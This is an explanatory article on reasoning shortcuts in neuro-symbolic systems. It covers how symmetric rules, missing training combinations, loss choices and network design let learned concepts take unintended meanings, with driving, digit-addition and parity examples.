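# How symmetries in logical rules make learned concepts ambiguous

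## Rules, concepts and how a concept can get the wrong meaning

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network takes raw input, such as a photograph, and outputs a small number of discrete properties, called concepts, such as "this digit is a 4" or "there is a red light". Fixed rules then turn the concepts into an answer. Researchers favour the design for tasks such as medical diagnosis and driving because the answers can comply with known regulations and a person can follow the reasoning from the concepts onward. Following that reasoning is only useful if each concept means what its name suggests, which developers rarely check directly. Annotating the concepts in every training image is expensive, so they usually train on the answers alone and expect the rules to make the network learn the intended concepts, but many rules don't ensure this.

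The standard example is a car that decides from a dashcam image whether to stop or go. Its network predicts whether the image shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light, and a rule tells the car to stop if either is present and otherwise go. Suppose the network has learned to predict a red light whenever either one is present, and never predicts a pedestrian. When someone crosses the road under a green light, the network predicts a red light and the rule correctly yields "stop". The system answers every training image correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that it would do so even if the training set contained every possible combination of lights and pedestrians.

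The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network under a different rule. Suppose the developers add an exception that lets emergency vehicles go during an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. When a person is in the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the exception applies and the vehicle drives on.

| In the image | Network's report | Answer under the ordinary rule | Answer under the emergency rule | Correct emergency answer |
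|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | go | stop |

The ordinary answers are all correct, but the emergency answers are wrong exactly when somebody is in the road. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the same example with an ambulance that may ignore red lights.

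Wrong meanings also cause problems when the concepts are used for other purposes. If a passenger asks why the car stopped, the explanation will be a red light that is not there. An engineer who tries to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians can prove only that it stops for whatever the network reports as a pedestrian. But a developer who only wants accurate answers under the original rule loses nothing. Marconato and colleagues make this point in their 2026 overview, and add that it is hard to gauge how often such errors occur in real applications. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks.

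### Why training on answers leaves room for this

Some notation makes the problem exact. Write x for the input and g for the true concepts behind it, so that in the driving example g is a pair of yes/no values, one for "pedestrian" and one for "red light". The network does not have access to g. It produces a probability p(c | x) for each possible combination of concept values c. The rules act as a function β that takes concept values to an output label y: β gives "go" when both values are "no" and "stop" in the other three cases. The probability that the whole system gives to a label is then

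p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c with β(c) = y.

The system computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts from which the rules derive that label. For example, the network might give an image a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and treat the two as independent. Three combinations lead to "stop": both present (0.18), red light alone (0.72) and pedestrian alone (0.02), for a total of 0.92. If the network instead gives 0.2 to "red light" and 0.9 to "pedestrian", the total is still 0.92.

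Training adjusts the network to raise the average of log p(y | x) over the training examples, each an input x with its correct label y. This average does not include the true concepts g. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that, to reach the maximum, the network must, for each training input, place all its probability on concept values that satisfy the rules together with the given label. How it divides the probability among those values makes no difference. Training can therefore push the network away from concepts that lead to a wrong answer, but it cannot distinguish between concepts that lead to the right one.

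Collecting more data of the same kind does not necessarily help. If β maps several combinations of concepts to the same label, a network can reach the maximum with the wrong combination even with unlimited examples. This ambiguity can arise even when the rules are correct, the labels are free of error and each input determines its true concepts, as the usual analysis assumes.

Probabilistic systems use the sum above. One example is DeepProbLog, a programming language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic. Logic Tensor Networks instead replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive learning works backwards from the known label to concept values that would explain it, then trains the network on those values. These designs can disagree when the network's concept predictions are uncertain. When the predictions are certain, all the designs return the label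 that ordinary logic gives. So a network that confidently mistakes pedestrians for red lights gets a perfect score under all of them, and switching designs does not remove the problem.

### One wrong reading and a wrong code

The driving example has only two concepts, which hides a distinction that matters for almost all of the theory. An arithmetic example shows it better. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to read handwritten digits without labels for the individual digits. Each training example was a pair of digit images labelled with their sum, and the rule was ordinary addition.

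A tiny version in the 2026 overview has two training examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. For the second pair alone, the network gets the label right if it reads the images as 3 and 2, but also as 2 and 3, 4 and 1, 1 and 4, 5 and 0, or 0 and 5. Each of these six readings is a concept assignment, meaning the concept values the network gives to one particular input. Any of them might be a one-off accident, for example because of sloppy handwriting.

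A grounding fixes which symbol the network outputs for each digit, wherever that digit appears. The intended grounding maps each digit to its own symbol. Another grounding maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6. It also fits both training examples, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, but it would give 2 instead of 6 as the sum of two 3s.

The pair with label 5 has six possible concept assignments, and the pair with label 9 has ten. The two pairs share no digits, so any choice for one can be combined with any choice for the other, and 60 groundings of the four digits fit the training set. If we add a third example, a 3 and a 4 with label 7, only six groundings remain, because the symbol for 3 now determines the symbols for 2, 4 and 5. The pair with label 5, considered by itself, still has the same six assignments. Extra examples can therefore reduce the number of groundings without reducing the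 number of concept assignments for any single example.

A grounding is a map α from true concepts to reported concepts, and it fits the training data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs there. In the digit example, the same map on single digits applies to each image. In the driving example, the map acts on the whole pair of concepts, sending "pedestrian, no red light" to "no pedestrian, red light". A reasoning shortcut is an unintended grounding that fits the training labels. Marconato and colleagues originally defined a shortcut as a concept distribution that reaches the maximum likelihood without matching the true one. Their definition also covers a network that divides its probability between concepts, for instance evenly between "pedestrian" and "red light" whenever either is present.

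The literature does not always distinguish groundings from assignments, and a count of solutions means little unless one knows which it covers. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the search for a grounding as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which one assigns values to variables subject to conditions. Their solutions are the groundings that satisfy the rules. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, extends this framework to variables with different ranges of values. When Xu applies it to scenes with two rendered objects, where the rule requires matching colour, shape and material, the twelve "solutions" are twelve possible scenes, which are concept assignments. Xu's definition counts every solution other than the intended one as a shortcut. This makes good sense for groundings but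 less for scenes, because two blue rubber cubes are not a wrong reading of two red metal stars unless a network mistakes one for the other.

### Permutations, groups and orbits

Some shortcuts can be described as permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of symbols, sending each symbol to exactly one symbol and no two to the same one, and it can always be reversed. For example, if two images must have labels that sum to 3, then reading every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 is a permutation that keeps the rule satisfied.

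Takemura and colleagues give an example with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 2. There are three kinds of image, A, B and C, and two rules: the symbol for B comes one step after the symbol for A, and the symbol for C comes one step after the symbol for B. The intended grounding assigns 0, 1, 2 to A, B, C. The only other assignments that satisfy the rules are 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. The rules fix the order of the symbols around the circle but not the starting point.

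Rotating every symbol by one step turns the intended grounding into 1, 2, 0. Another step gives 2, 0, 1, and a third restores the original. The three rotations are therefore by zero, one and two steps. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the three, and each can be undone by one of them, since one step followed by two makes a full turn. A set of reversible changes that has these properties and includes the change that does nothing is called a group. Takemura and colleagues define the automorphism group of a problem as all the permutations of its symbols that turn every solution into a solution. Here it contains only the three rotations. Swapping 0 and 1, for example, would turn the intended grounding into 1, 0, 2, in which B's symbol no longer follows A's. A test that only swapped two symbols at a time would therefore miss the two shortcuts these rules allow.

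The orbit of a solution is the set of all solutions that the group's changes can turn it into. In the circle, the three groundings form one orbit. An orbit's size is the number of changes in the group divided by the number that leave the starting solution unchanged. Here only the rotation by zero steps does that, so the orbit has 3 / 1 = 3 members. Even with only one orbit, the concepts can still get the wrong meaning, because two of the three groundings are wrong.

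The preprint *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) takes this idea furthest. Relabelings that preserve the output form a group, and the preprint describes the concepts that a system can confuse with one another as an orbit of that group. These relabelings matter for training because they also leave the likelihood unchanged. However, groups contain only reversible changes, and it is not obvious that a network which reports "red light" for two different things has made one.

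### From odd results to a research subject

Shortcuts turned up in neuro-symbolic systems before anyone had a theory of them. The 2026 overview traces the first observations to the 2018 work on DeepProbLog. Manhaeve and colleagues described its digit network as producing a "latent representation", because no training label referred to a single digit. The same paper included a game with two coins and an urn of red and blue balls. The player wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads, and the system has to learn what heads and tails look like from wins and losses alone. The rule is an "or", like the rule for stopping. An extended version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), included a task in which two coin networks could give matching answers while both labelled heads as tails and tails as heads.

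Formal analysis began in 2023 with a paper on continual learning, in which a system faces a sequence of tasks. The paper introduced the term "reasoning shortcuts" and the theorem about maximum likelihood. Its digit example used only pairs with the sums 6, 10 and 12. Many groundings fit these pairs, and Marconato and colleagues reported that DeepProbLog learns an unintended one in practice. A second paper that year defined reasoning shortcuts in general, showed how to count them for a given task, and listed conditions under which they occur.

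*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a common set of arithmetic, logical and driving tasks on which shortcuts are possible. It includes generators for new data, measures of how well a network's concepts match the true ones, and a program that counts a task's shortcuts before training. Its driving tasks are much larger than the example above, with four possible actions and twenty concepts.

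The account in terms of groups and orbits is much newer, and most of its exact results date from 2026. They come largely from the peer-reviewed paper by Takemura and colleagues and from the single-author preprint of August 2026 in which Xu extends their framework and disputes how it applies to the rsbench tasks.

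## The case that symmetric rules are the source

The simplest explanation of reasoning shortcuts is that the rules cause them. If swapping two concepts never changes the answer the rules give, no number of correct answers can show which concept is which. The car's rule joins "pedestrian" and "red light" with an "or", so swapping them never changes the decision. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that shortcuts arise "naturally from certain symmetries in the symbolic component" of a system. Takemura and colleagues omit "certain" in their key observation that "reasoning shortcuts arise from symmetries in the constraint structure". *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* makes the strongest claim, that confusable concepts are orbits.

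A short proof shows that every symmetry of the rules turns a best grounding into another grounding that is just as good. It is much harder to show that every shortcut comes from a symmetry.

### Why a symmetry leaves the likelihood unchanged

A reversible relabeling σ of the combinations of concept values preserves the rules' labels if β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every combination c. For the car, σ can swap "pedestrian, no red light" with "red light, no pedestrian" and leave the other two combinations unchanged.

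Now build a second network out of the first. Whatever probability the first network gives to c, the second gives to σ(c). If p stands for the first network's probabilities and q for the second's, then q(σ(c) | x) = p(c | x). The two systems give every label the same probability:

1. The second system's probability for a label y is the sum of q(d | x) over all combinations d with β(d) = y.
2. Because σ is reversible, each d equals σ(c) for exactly one c. The sum therefore runs over all c with β(σ(c)) = y, and each term q(σ(c) | x) equals p(c | x).
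3. Because β(σ(c)) = β(c), these are the combinations c with β(c) = y. The sum of p(c | x) over them is p(y | x).

This argument holds for any input and label, however good the network is, throughout training and for any number of training examples. The two networks always have the same average log-likelihood, so if one maximizes it, the other does too.

The same reasoning works for groundings. Suppose a grounding α fits the labels, so that β(α(g)) = β(g) for the true concepts g. Applying σ afterwards gives β(σ(α(g))) = β(α(g)) = β(g), so the combined map also fits. If α is the intended grounding, the combined map is σ. Every symmetry other than the identity is therefore a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it.

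For the car, this shortcut reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. Its ordinary decisions are all correct. Under the emergency rule it drives on when a person is in the road under a green light, and it stops for a red light at an empty crossing, where the exception would let it go. (The network in the earlier driving example made a different mistake. It merged the two concepts into one, which no reversible relabeling can do.)

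If any reversible relabeling counts, symmetry accounts for every confusion between combinations of concept values. When two combinations have the same label, swapping them and leaving the others alone preserves every label, so the swap is a symmetry and the two are in the same orbit. The orbits are therefore exactly the sets of combinations that share a label. The homotopy preprint illustrates this with images of the digits 0 to 5 and a rule that gives label 0 to the digit 0, label 1 to the digits 1 and 2, and label 2 to the digits 3, 4 and 5. The rule has 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 symmetries. The digit 0 is alone in its orbit, so a network that predicts every label correctly must read it correctly, but the network can still mistake a 1 for a 2 or a 3 for a 5.

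An explanation this broad adds little to the fact that the combinations share a label. Addition, for example, has a symmetry that exchanges the pair "3 and 2" with the pair "5 and 0" and leaves every other pair alone. A network that reads one digit at a time cannot apply this symmetry, because it would have to read a 3 as a 5 only when the other image shows a 2. Predicting what a network might learn therefore requires knowing which relabelings it can make.

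### Two bits and their negation

The XOR ("exclusive or") rule illustrates this. Each input consists of two images, each showing a bit (0 or 1), and the label is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. If one network reads both images separately, it uses the same map from true bits to reported bits in both positions, and only four such maps exist.

| What the network reports | Label for 0, 0 | Label for 0, 1 | Label for 1, 0 | Label for 1, 1 |
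|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the opposite bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, so exactly two groundings are consistent with them, the intended one and its negation. The symmetry behind this is the negation of both bits, which doesn't change whether they are equal.

The invariance also holds while the network is still uncertain. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the first bit being 1 and 0.2 to the second, the probability of label 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Negating both bits changes their probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, and the probability of label 1 is still 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

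But the network can't stay uncertain and still reach the maximum. When it predicts the two bits independently, the label 1 has probability 1 only if one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. Training therefore pushes the network to commit to one of the two conventions, and the labels fit both equally well. The homotopy preprint reports a test of this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the bit says whether a digit is odd or even. Of 20 networks that started from different random weights, 11 settled on the reversed convention, about as many as one would expect from tossing a coin. The average confidence was 0.98. When a different training objective pushed the same design towards an even split between the conventions, every bit's probability went to one half and the accuracy on the labels fell to 50.1%, which is chance.

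The result changes with three bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Negating all three changes the label, since 0, 0, 0 has label 0 and 1, 1, 1 has label 1. If a single network reads each bit separately, only the intended grounding fits the labels. If each bit has its own network, negating any two bits preserves the label, so four groundings fit, including the intended one. If one network reads all the images together and can output any combination, then for each of the eight inputs it can output any of the four combinations with the right label.

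| Groundings that get every label right | Two bits | Three bits |
|---|---|---|
| one network, applied to each bit separately | 2 | 1 |
| a separate network for each bit | 2 | 4 |
| one network that reads all bits together | 2⁴ = 16 | 4⁸ = 65,536 |

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used the three-bit rule to show that ambiguity can remain even when the training set contains every possible input. This is true for the network that reads all bits together. They also called shortcuts "chiefly a property of the prior knowledge", meaning the rules. The word "chiefly" is needed because the same rule leaves 1, 4 or 65,536 groundings depending on the network, as the table shows. For relabelings of values, Xu states the general principle that a network shared between positions of the same type must apply the same relabeling to all of them, while separate networks can apply a different one in each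 position.

Negation causes the same trouble for contrast-consistent search, a method that tries to find, without any labels, what a language model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. For each yes/no question, it forms two statements, one for each answer, and trains a small classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activations to output a probability of truth for each. If these probabilities are p and q, the loss for the question is (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)². The first term is smallest when p and q add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from settling on one half for both. Exchanging p and q changes neither term, so a probe that marks every true statement as false and every false statement as true has the same loss as the correct one. Burns and colleagues knew this and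 evaluated the probe using whichever of the two readings was more accurate. The loss is a sum over questions, so exchanging p and q for any subset of them also leaves it unchanged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss by tracking that property instead of the truth. In one experiment, they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the prompts, and the probes often learned to detect which word had been added.

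### Groundings as solutions to a constraint problem

The XOR groundings are easy to list by hand. For larger rules, it helps to use the constraint problem of Takemura and colleagues. Its variables are the network's outputs, one for each kind of image, such as "images of a 4", and its values are the concept symbols. A mapping from kinds of image to symbols is valid if it satisfies every rule.

Most of their theory covers only one-to-one mappings, in which each kind of image gets its own symbol and every symbol is used. They justify this by saying that a classifier should use every class exactly once, and that the harder shortcuts are the ones that do. This assumption also favours the symmetry account, because it excludes mappings that give two kinds of image the same symbol, and any one-to-one mapping can be turned into any other by permuting the symbols.

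Their first example has images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and two rules: the symbols assigned to 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the symbols assigned to 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one mappings from digits to symbols satisfy both rules.

| Symbol for 0 | Symbol for 1 | Symbol for 2 | Symbol for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
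| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the intended mapping. Takemura and colleagues explain the eight by the fact that no rule connects the two sums, so that one can rearrange each sum independently. Two independent swaps only produce the first four rows, though. In the other four, the symbols 0 and 3 have also traded places with 1 and 2. A symmetry of these rules is any permutation that sends symbols adding up to 3 to symbols adding up to 3, and there are exactly eight of these. Applied to the intended mapping, they give the eight rows, so all the solutions lie in one orbit and symmetry explains every shortcut. If one tells the system that an image of a 1 must get the symbol 1, only the first and third rows remain. (Takemura and colleagues give four as the remaining number, which is correct only if different images may share a symbol.)

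When mappings are one-to-one, rules are ambiguous if they have a symmetry, meaning a permutation of the symbols that preserves the rules, that changes at least one symbol. Some image has that symbol, so applying the permutation produces a different valid mapping. For the same reason, two different symmetries never give the same result when applied to the same mapping. Every orbit therefore has as many members as there are symmetries, and the number of valid mappings is the number of symmetries times the number of orbits. The four-image rules have 8 symmetries and one orbit, so they allow 8 valid mappings. The circle of three symbols has 3 symmetries and one orbit, so it allows 3.

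### A test that swaps two symbols

Listing every valid mapping quickly becomes impractical, since ten digits have 3,628,800 one-to-one mappings. Takemura and colleagues therefore look for a simple property that rules must have to determine the concepts uniquely. They call a set of rules discriminative if swapping two symbols never turns a valid mapping into another valid one. Checking the intended mapping of ten digits takes only 45 swaps. The four-image rules are not discriminative, because swapping 1 and 2 turns the first row of the table into the second.

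Their first theorem is that rules without shortcuts must be discriminative. The proof assumes that the intended mapping is the only valid one and picks any two symbols, s and t. The mapping is one-to-one and there are as many kinds of image as symbols, so one kind of image maps to s and another to t. Swapping s and t therefore gives a different mapping, which must violate a rule because only the intended mapping is valid. This holds for every pair of symbols, so the rules are discriminative.

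The proof requires every symbol to have at least one image. If two symbols had none, swapping them would leave the mapping unchanged, so it would still be valid. The rules would then fail the test even if they allowed only one mapping.

Failing the test therefore proves that a shortcut exists, but rules can pass it and still allow shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues show this with the circle of three symbols. Every swap of two symbols reverses the order around the circle and breaks a rule, so the rules are discriminative, yet the two rotations remain as shortcuts. A rotation by one step is equivalent to two successive swaps, and the first swap gives an invalid mapping, so a test that stops there never checks the rotation.

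Rules can pass the swap test and still allow arbitrarily many shortcuts. For example, if ten symbols are arranged on a circle and there are ten kinds of image, the valid mappings are the ten rotations. No swap of two symbols can turn one valid mapping into another, because a swap leaves eight symbols in place and a rotation by one to nine steps moves all ten. These rules therefore pass the test, even though nine of the ten valid mappings are shortcuts.

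Rules can also pass the test and still allow shortcuts that are not rotations. Suppose the four-image example has a third rule requiring the symbols for 0 and 1 to add up to 1. Only two rows of the table still qualify, the intended mapping 0, 1, 2, 3 and the mapping 1, 0, 3, 2. The second mapping exchanges 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 at the same time, and either exchange alone breaks a sum. The rules are now discriminative, but a network can still learn the wrong mapping.

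Rules that connect all the images can still leave the concepts ambiguous. Takemura and colleagues draw a graph that links two kinds of image if some rule mentions both. In the original four-image example, the graph has two separate parts, so rearranging one sum doesn't affect the other. In the circle, the graph is a connected chain from A to B to C, but two shortcuts remain. The graph for the four-image example with the third rule is also connected. Connection prevents separate parts from changing independently, but it doesn't rule out a relabeling that changes all the symbols at once.

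### What the argument takes from constraint programming

Researchers in constraint programming, who develop general methods for problems of this form, studied such symmetries long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. For instance, a program that assigns jobs to two identical machines wastes time if it considers every schedule again with the machines swapped. Programmers prevent this by adding constraints that keep only one version of each schedule, a technique called symmetry breaking. Takemura and colleagues present their work as an extension of this research.

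A programmer who wants any solution to the circle can fix A's symbol at 0, 1 or 2, since all three versions are equally good. In a neuro-symbolic system, only 0 gives the intended concepts, and the other two choices produce a shortcut. Breaking the symmetry at random removes the ambiguity but gives the network a wrong meaning two times out of three. Information about which choice is correct has to come from outside the symmetric rules.

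The older research also shows that a symmetry can cause shortcuts only if it changes the intended solution. Xu recalls an example by Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, who studied permutations of variable-value pairs, such as "the first variable has the value 2". The example is a problem with three variables, three possible values for each, and a single solution, which uses three of the nine pairs. Permuting these three pairs among themselves and the other six among themselves leaves the solution unchanged, so the problem has 3! × 6! = 4,320 symmetries but no ambiguity. The permutations of symbols that Takemura and colleagues use always change the intended solution, because they only consider one-to-one mappings.

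The proof also requires the symmetry to be exact. The homotopy preprint acknowledges that many tasks have only approximate symmetries, where a relabeling preserves the label for most inputs but not all. The third step of the proof then fails, and the relabeled network has a lower likelihood on the exceptions. If the training set contains enough exceptions, training favors the intended concepts, although the difference in likelihood may be small. The preprint's experiments use handwritten digits and a handful of concepts, with rules designed to have exact symmetries.

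Even with exact rules and one-to-one mappings, nobody has proved the converse, that every shortcut comes from a symmetry. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the only symmetry is the one that changes nothing, then no symmetry relates two different valid mappings. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not mean that there is only one valid mapping. A permutation can turn one solution into another but turn a third into something invalid, in which case it is not a symmetry of the rules. Takemura and colleagues mention this possibility, and they call finding conditions that guarantee a single mapping the most pressing open problem.

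## The case that rules are one cause among four

Whether the intended grounding is the only one that fits depends on more than the rules. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of reasoning shortcuts in a task and used it to identify four causes: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the loss, and the groundings that the network can learn. They called the rules "the main factor". Their 2026 overview lists the same four causes side by side, with an example of each.

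The formula counts the groundings α that the network can learn and that satisfy β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, then subtracts one for the intended grounding. The rules determine β, each new combination in the data adds a condition, an extra loss term can add another, and the network determines which groundings are candidates.

The formula counts only groundings that always map the same true concepts to the same combination. For probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, under the usual assumptions, any other network that reaches the maximum likelihood is a mixture of these groundings, so if the count is zero, no shortcuts of any kind remain.

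### The same rule under different networks

Suppose each input shows two bits, a and b, and the training data contain all four combinations. If M combinations share a label, a network that reads both bits at once can output any of the M for each of them without changing the label, so that label multiplies the number of possible groundings by M^M. A network that reads one bit at a time has far fewer possible groundings.

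| Rule | Labels for 0,0; 0,1; 1,0; 1,1 | Groundings if the network reads both bits at once | Groundings if it reads each bit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| a XOR b | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 16 | 2 |
| a or b | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 27 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues use the first and last rules to show that the rules matter, because 2a + b gives every combination its own label while "or" gives three combinations the same one. But the table also shows that the ranking of rules by ambiguity depends on the network. "Or" is the most ambiguous of the four for a network that reads both bits at once, but it is harmless for a network that reads them separately. Swapping a and b is a symmetry of "or", but a network that sees one bit at a time cannot make the swap. The car's network can, because the pedestrian and the red light appear in the same image.

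Merging is the other reason symmetry does not fully explain the ambiguity. Of the 27 groundings for "or", only 1 × 3! = 6 are reversible. The other 21 map two or more different combinations to the same one, as the car does when it labels everything that should make it stop as a red light.

### Combinations that the data leave out

To fit the training data, a relabeling of concepts only has to preserve the labels of combinations that occur there. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two tiny addition tasks. If the only training example is a pair of zeros with the label 0, the network must read a 0 correctly. If the only example is a 0 and a 1 with the label 1, a network that reads each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0 also gets the label right. Exchanging 0 and 1 is not a symmetry of addition, since it turns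 0 + 0 into 1 + 1. It preserves the label in the second task only because the data contain no pair of equal digits.

The same thing happens in the earlier example with the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, where addition is no longer ambiguous once a shared network sees enough pairs. The pairs 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 fit 60 groundings. Marconato and colleagues add 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the network to read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4, which leaves six groundings that differ in how they read 2 and 3. The second fixes the 3 and therefore the 2, so only the intended grounding remains.

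Missing combinations cause a further problem for a network that processes everything at once. If the car's training images never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can output anything for that combination, and the number of groundings rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. One of the nine additional groundings labels every training image correctly but outputs "neither" for the missing combination, so the car drives on.

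### What the loss can and cannot rule out

Training on labels alone does not penalize a network for merging digits. One of the 60 groundings reads 2 and 5 as 4, 3 as 1, and 4 as 5. It gets both labels right, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a reconstruction loss, which trains a second network to redraw the input from the reported concepts. A reported 4 could stand for a 2 or a 5, so the second network can't reliably redraw the digit, and this grounding no longer reaches the best possible loss.

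A reconstruction loss removes all 24 groundings that merge digits and leaves the 36 that give each digit its own symbol. The theory of Takemura and colleagues assumes this one-to-one property, so training with such a loss is one way to justify it. The loss does not rule out any of the remaining permutations. It is also hard to apply to dashcam images, because the network would have to separate a pedestrian from the background before redrawing them.

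Smoothing, another change to the loss, can make the problem worse. It penalizes a network for being too confident in one combination, which discourages confident shortcuts and the intended grounding equally. A network can satisfy both the rules and the smoothing term by splitting its probability evenly between two combinations with the same label, without learning which one is correct.

### Why three bits differ from two

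For three-bit parity, a single network that reads each bit separately leaves one grounding, while separate networks for the three bits leave four. Both cases use the same rule and training data, so the difference comes entirely from whether the bits share a network. The counting argument works for any number of bits.

If the network output the same value for a 0 and a 1 in some position, changing that bit would change the correct label but not the system's answer. For each position, the network must therefore either keep the bit or negate it. Each negation reverses the answer, so the answer is right only if the network negates the bits in an even number of positions.

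Separate networks can negate any even number of positions, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ groundings for n bits. A shared network must negate all positions or none, which gives two groundings when n is even and one when n is odd. For two bits, both designs leave two groundings.

The rule has the same symmetries in both designs, but a shared network cannot apply those that treat positions differently. A supporter of the symmetry account can accommodate this by counting only the symmetries that the network can apply, though that requires knowing the network's design.

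Wang and colleagues published a simple test for shared networks in 2023, and Marconato and colleagues include it in their overview. A rule passes if, among inputs in which every position has the same concept value, different values always give different labels. Three-bit parity passes because 0, 0, 0 has the label 0 and 1, 1, 1 has the label 1. Two-bit parity fails because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both have the label 0. If a rule passes, a small error rate on the labels guarantees a small error rate on the concepts.

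To see why, suppose that each input has three independent images and that a tenth of all images are zeros that the network misreads as ones. One input in a thousand then consists of three such images, and the system gets its label wrong. So the concept error must go to zero if the label error does, but it can still be considerable when the label error is very small. For k positions, the bound on the concept error shrinks only with the k-th root of the label error.

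Addition also passes the test, because adding each digit to itself gives a different sum. But if the training set contains only the pair 0 and 1, the digits remain ambiguous. The guarantee depends on the rule, the network, and the training set, which must include repeated values.

### When the system learns the rules as well

All of this assumes that the rules are fixed. Some systems learn the rules together with the concepts. If they learn both from the labels alone, the rules can't determine what the concepts mean, because even a relabeling that isn't a symmetry can leave every answer correct. Let σ be any reversible relabeling of the concept combinations. If the network reports σ(g) instead of g, the system can learn a rule that first undoes σ and then applies β, which gives the correct answer, β(σ⁻¹(σ(g))) = β(g). In three-bit parity, for instance, a shared network can negate every bit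 if the system learns to output 1 when an even number of the reported bits are 1.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) accepts some of these relabelings. When a system learns its own rules, its concepts have no names until someone assigns them, so it doesn't matter whether the network uses 0 or 1 for a given property. The paper accepts a solution if each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, possibly in a different order and with its values renamed, and the learned rules undo these changes. It calls any other solution that reaches the maximum likelihood a joint reasoning shortcut.

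For example, a network could output the bit a as its first concept and a XOR b as its second. The learned rules can recover both bits, so every label is right, but the second concept doesn't correspond to any single true concept. This is a joint shortcut even though no information is lost. If the rules are fixed, the definition reduces to the ordinary one, and the 2023 formula gives the number of joint shortcuts.

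Missing data are especially harmful here. In one of their tasks, the system must determine whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training set leaves out every pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one. The system can learn to label each digit 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second label from the first. This gives the correct answer for every pair in the training set, 0 when both digits are even or both are odd and 1 when an odd digit comes before an even one, but it gives −1 for the missing pairs.

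Bortolotti and colleagues trained a neural network with a learned rule layer on this task and measured its predictions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The network scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Adding labels for every digit raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. Also training the rule layer directly on the true digits raised it to 0.97, but the score for the learned rule was still only 0.69 and varied widely between runs.

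Learned rules don't always fail, though. On ordinary addition, the same type of network scored 0.99 for its concepts and 1.00 for its rules, and Bortolotti and colleagues prove that this task has no joint shortcuts. But they computed these scores after matching the learned concepts to human annotations, so although the labels were enough to separate the ten digits, the digits' names came from the annotations.

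### One bound for rules, data and network

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much damage shortcuts can do, rather than how many there are. They define the shortcut risk as the network's loss on the true concepts minus its label loss on the training set. If the risk is large, the system predicts labels well and concepts badly.

They measure the complexity of the rules by D, the number of concept combinations that contradict a label, averaged over the labels in the data. C is the total number of combinations. For the car, C is 4. "Go" contradicts three combinations and "stop" contradicts one, so D is 2 if the two labels are equally common. D reaches its maximum, C − 1, when every label allows only one combination.

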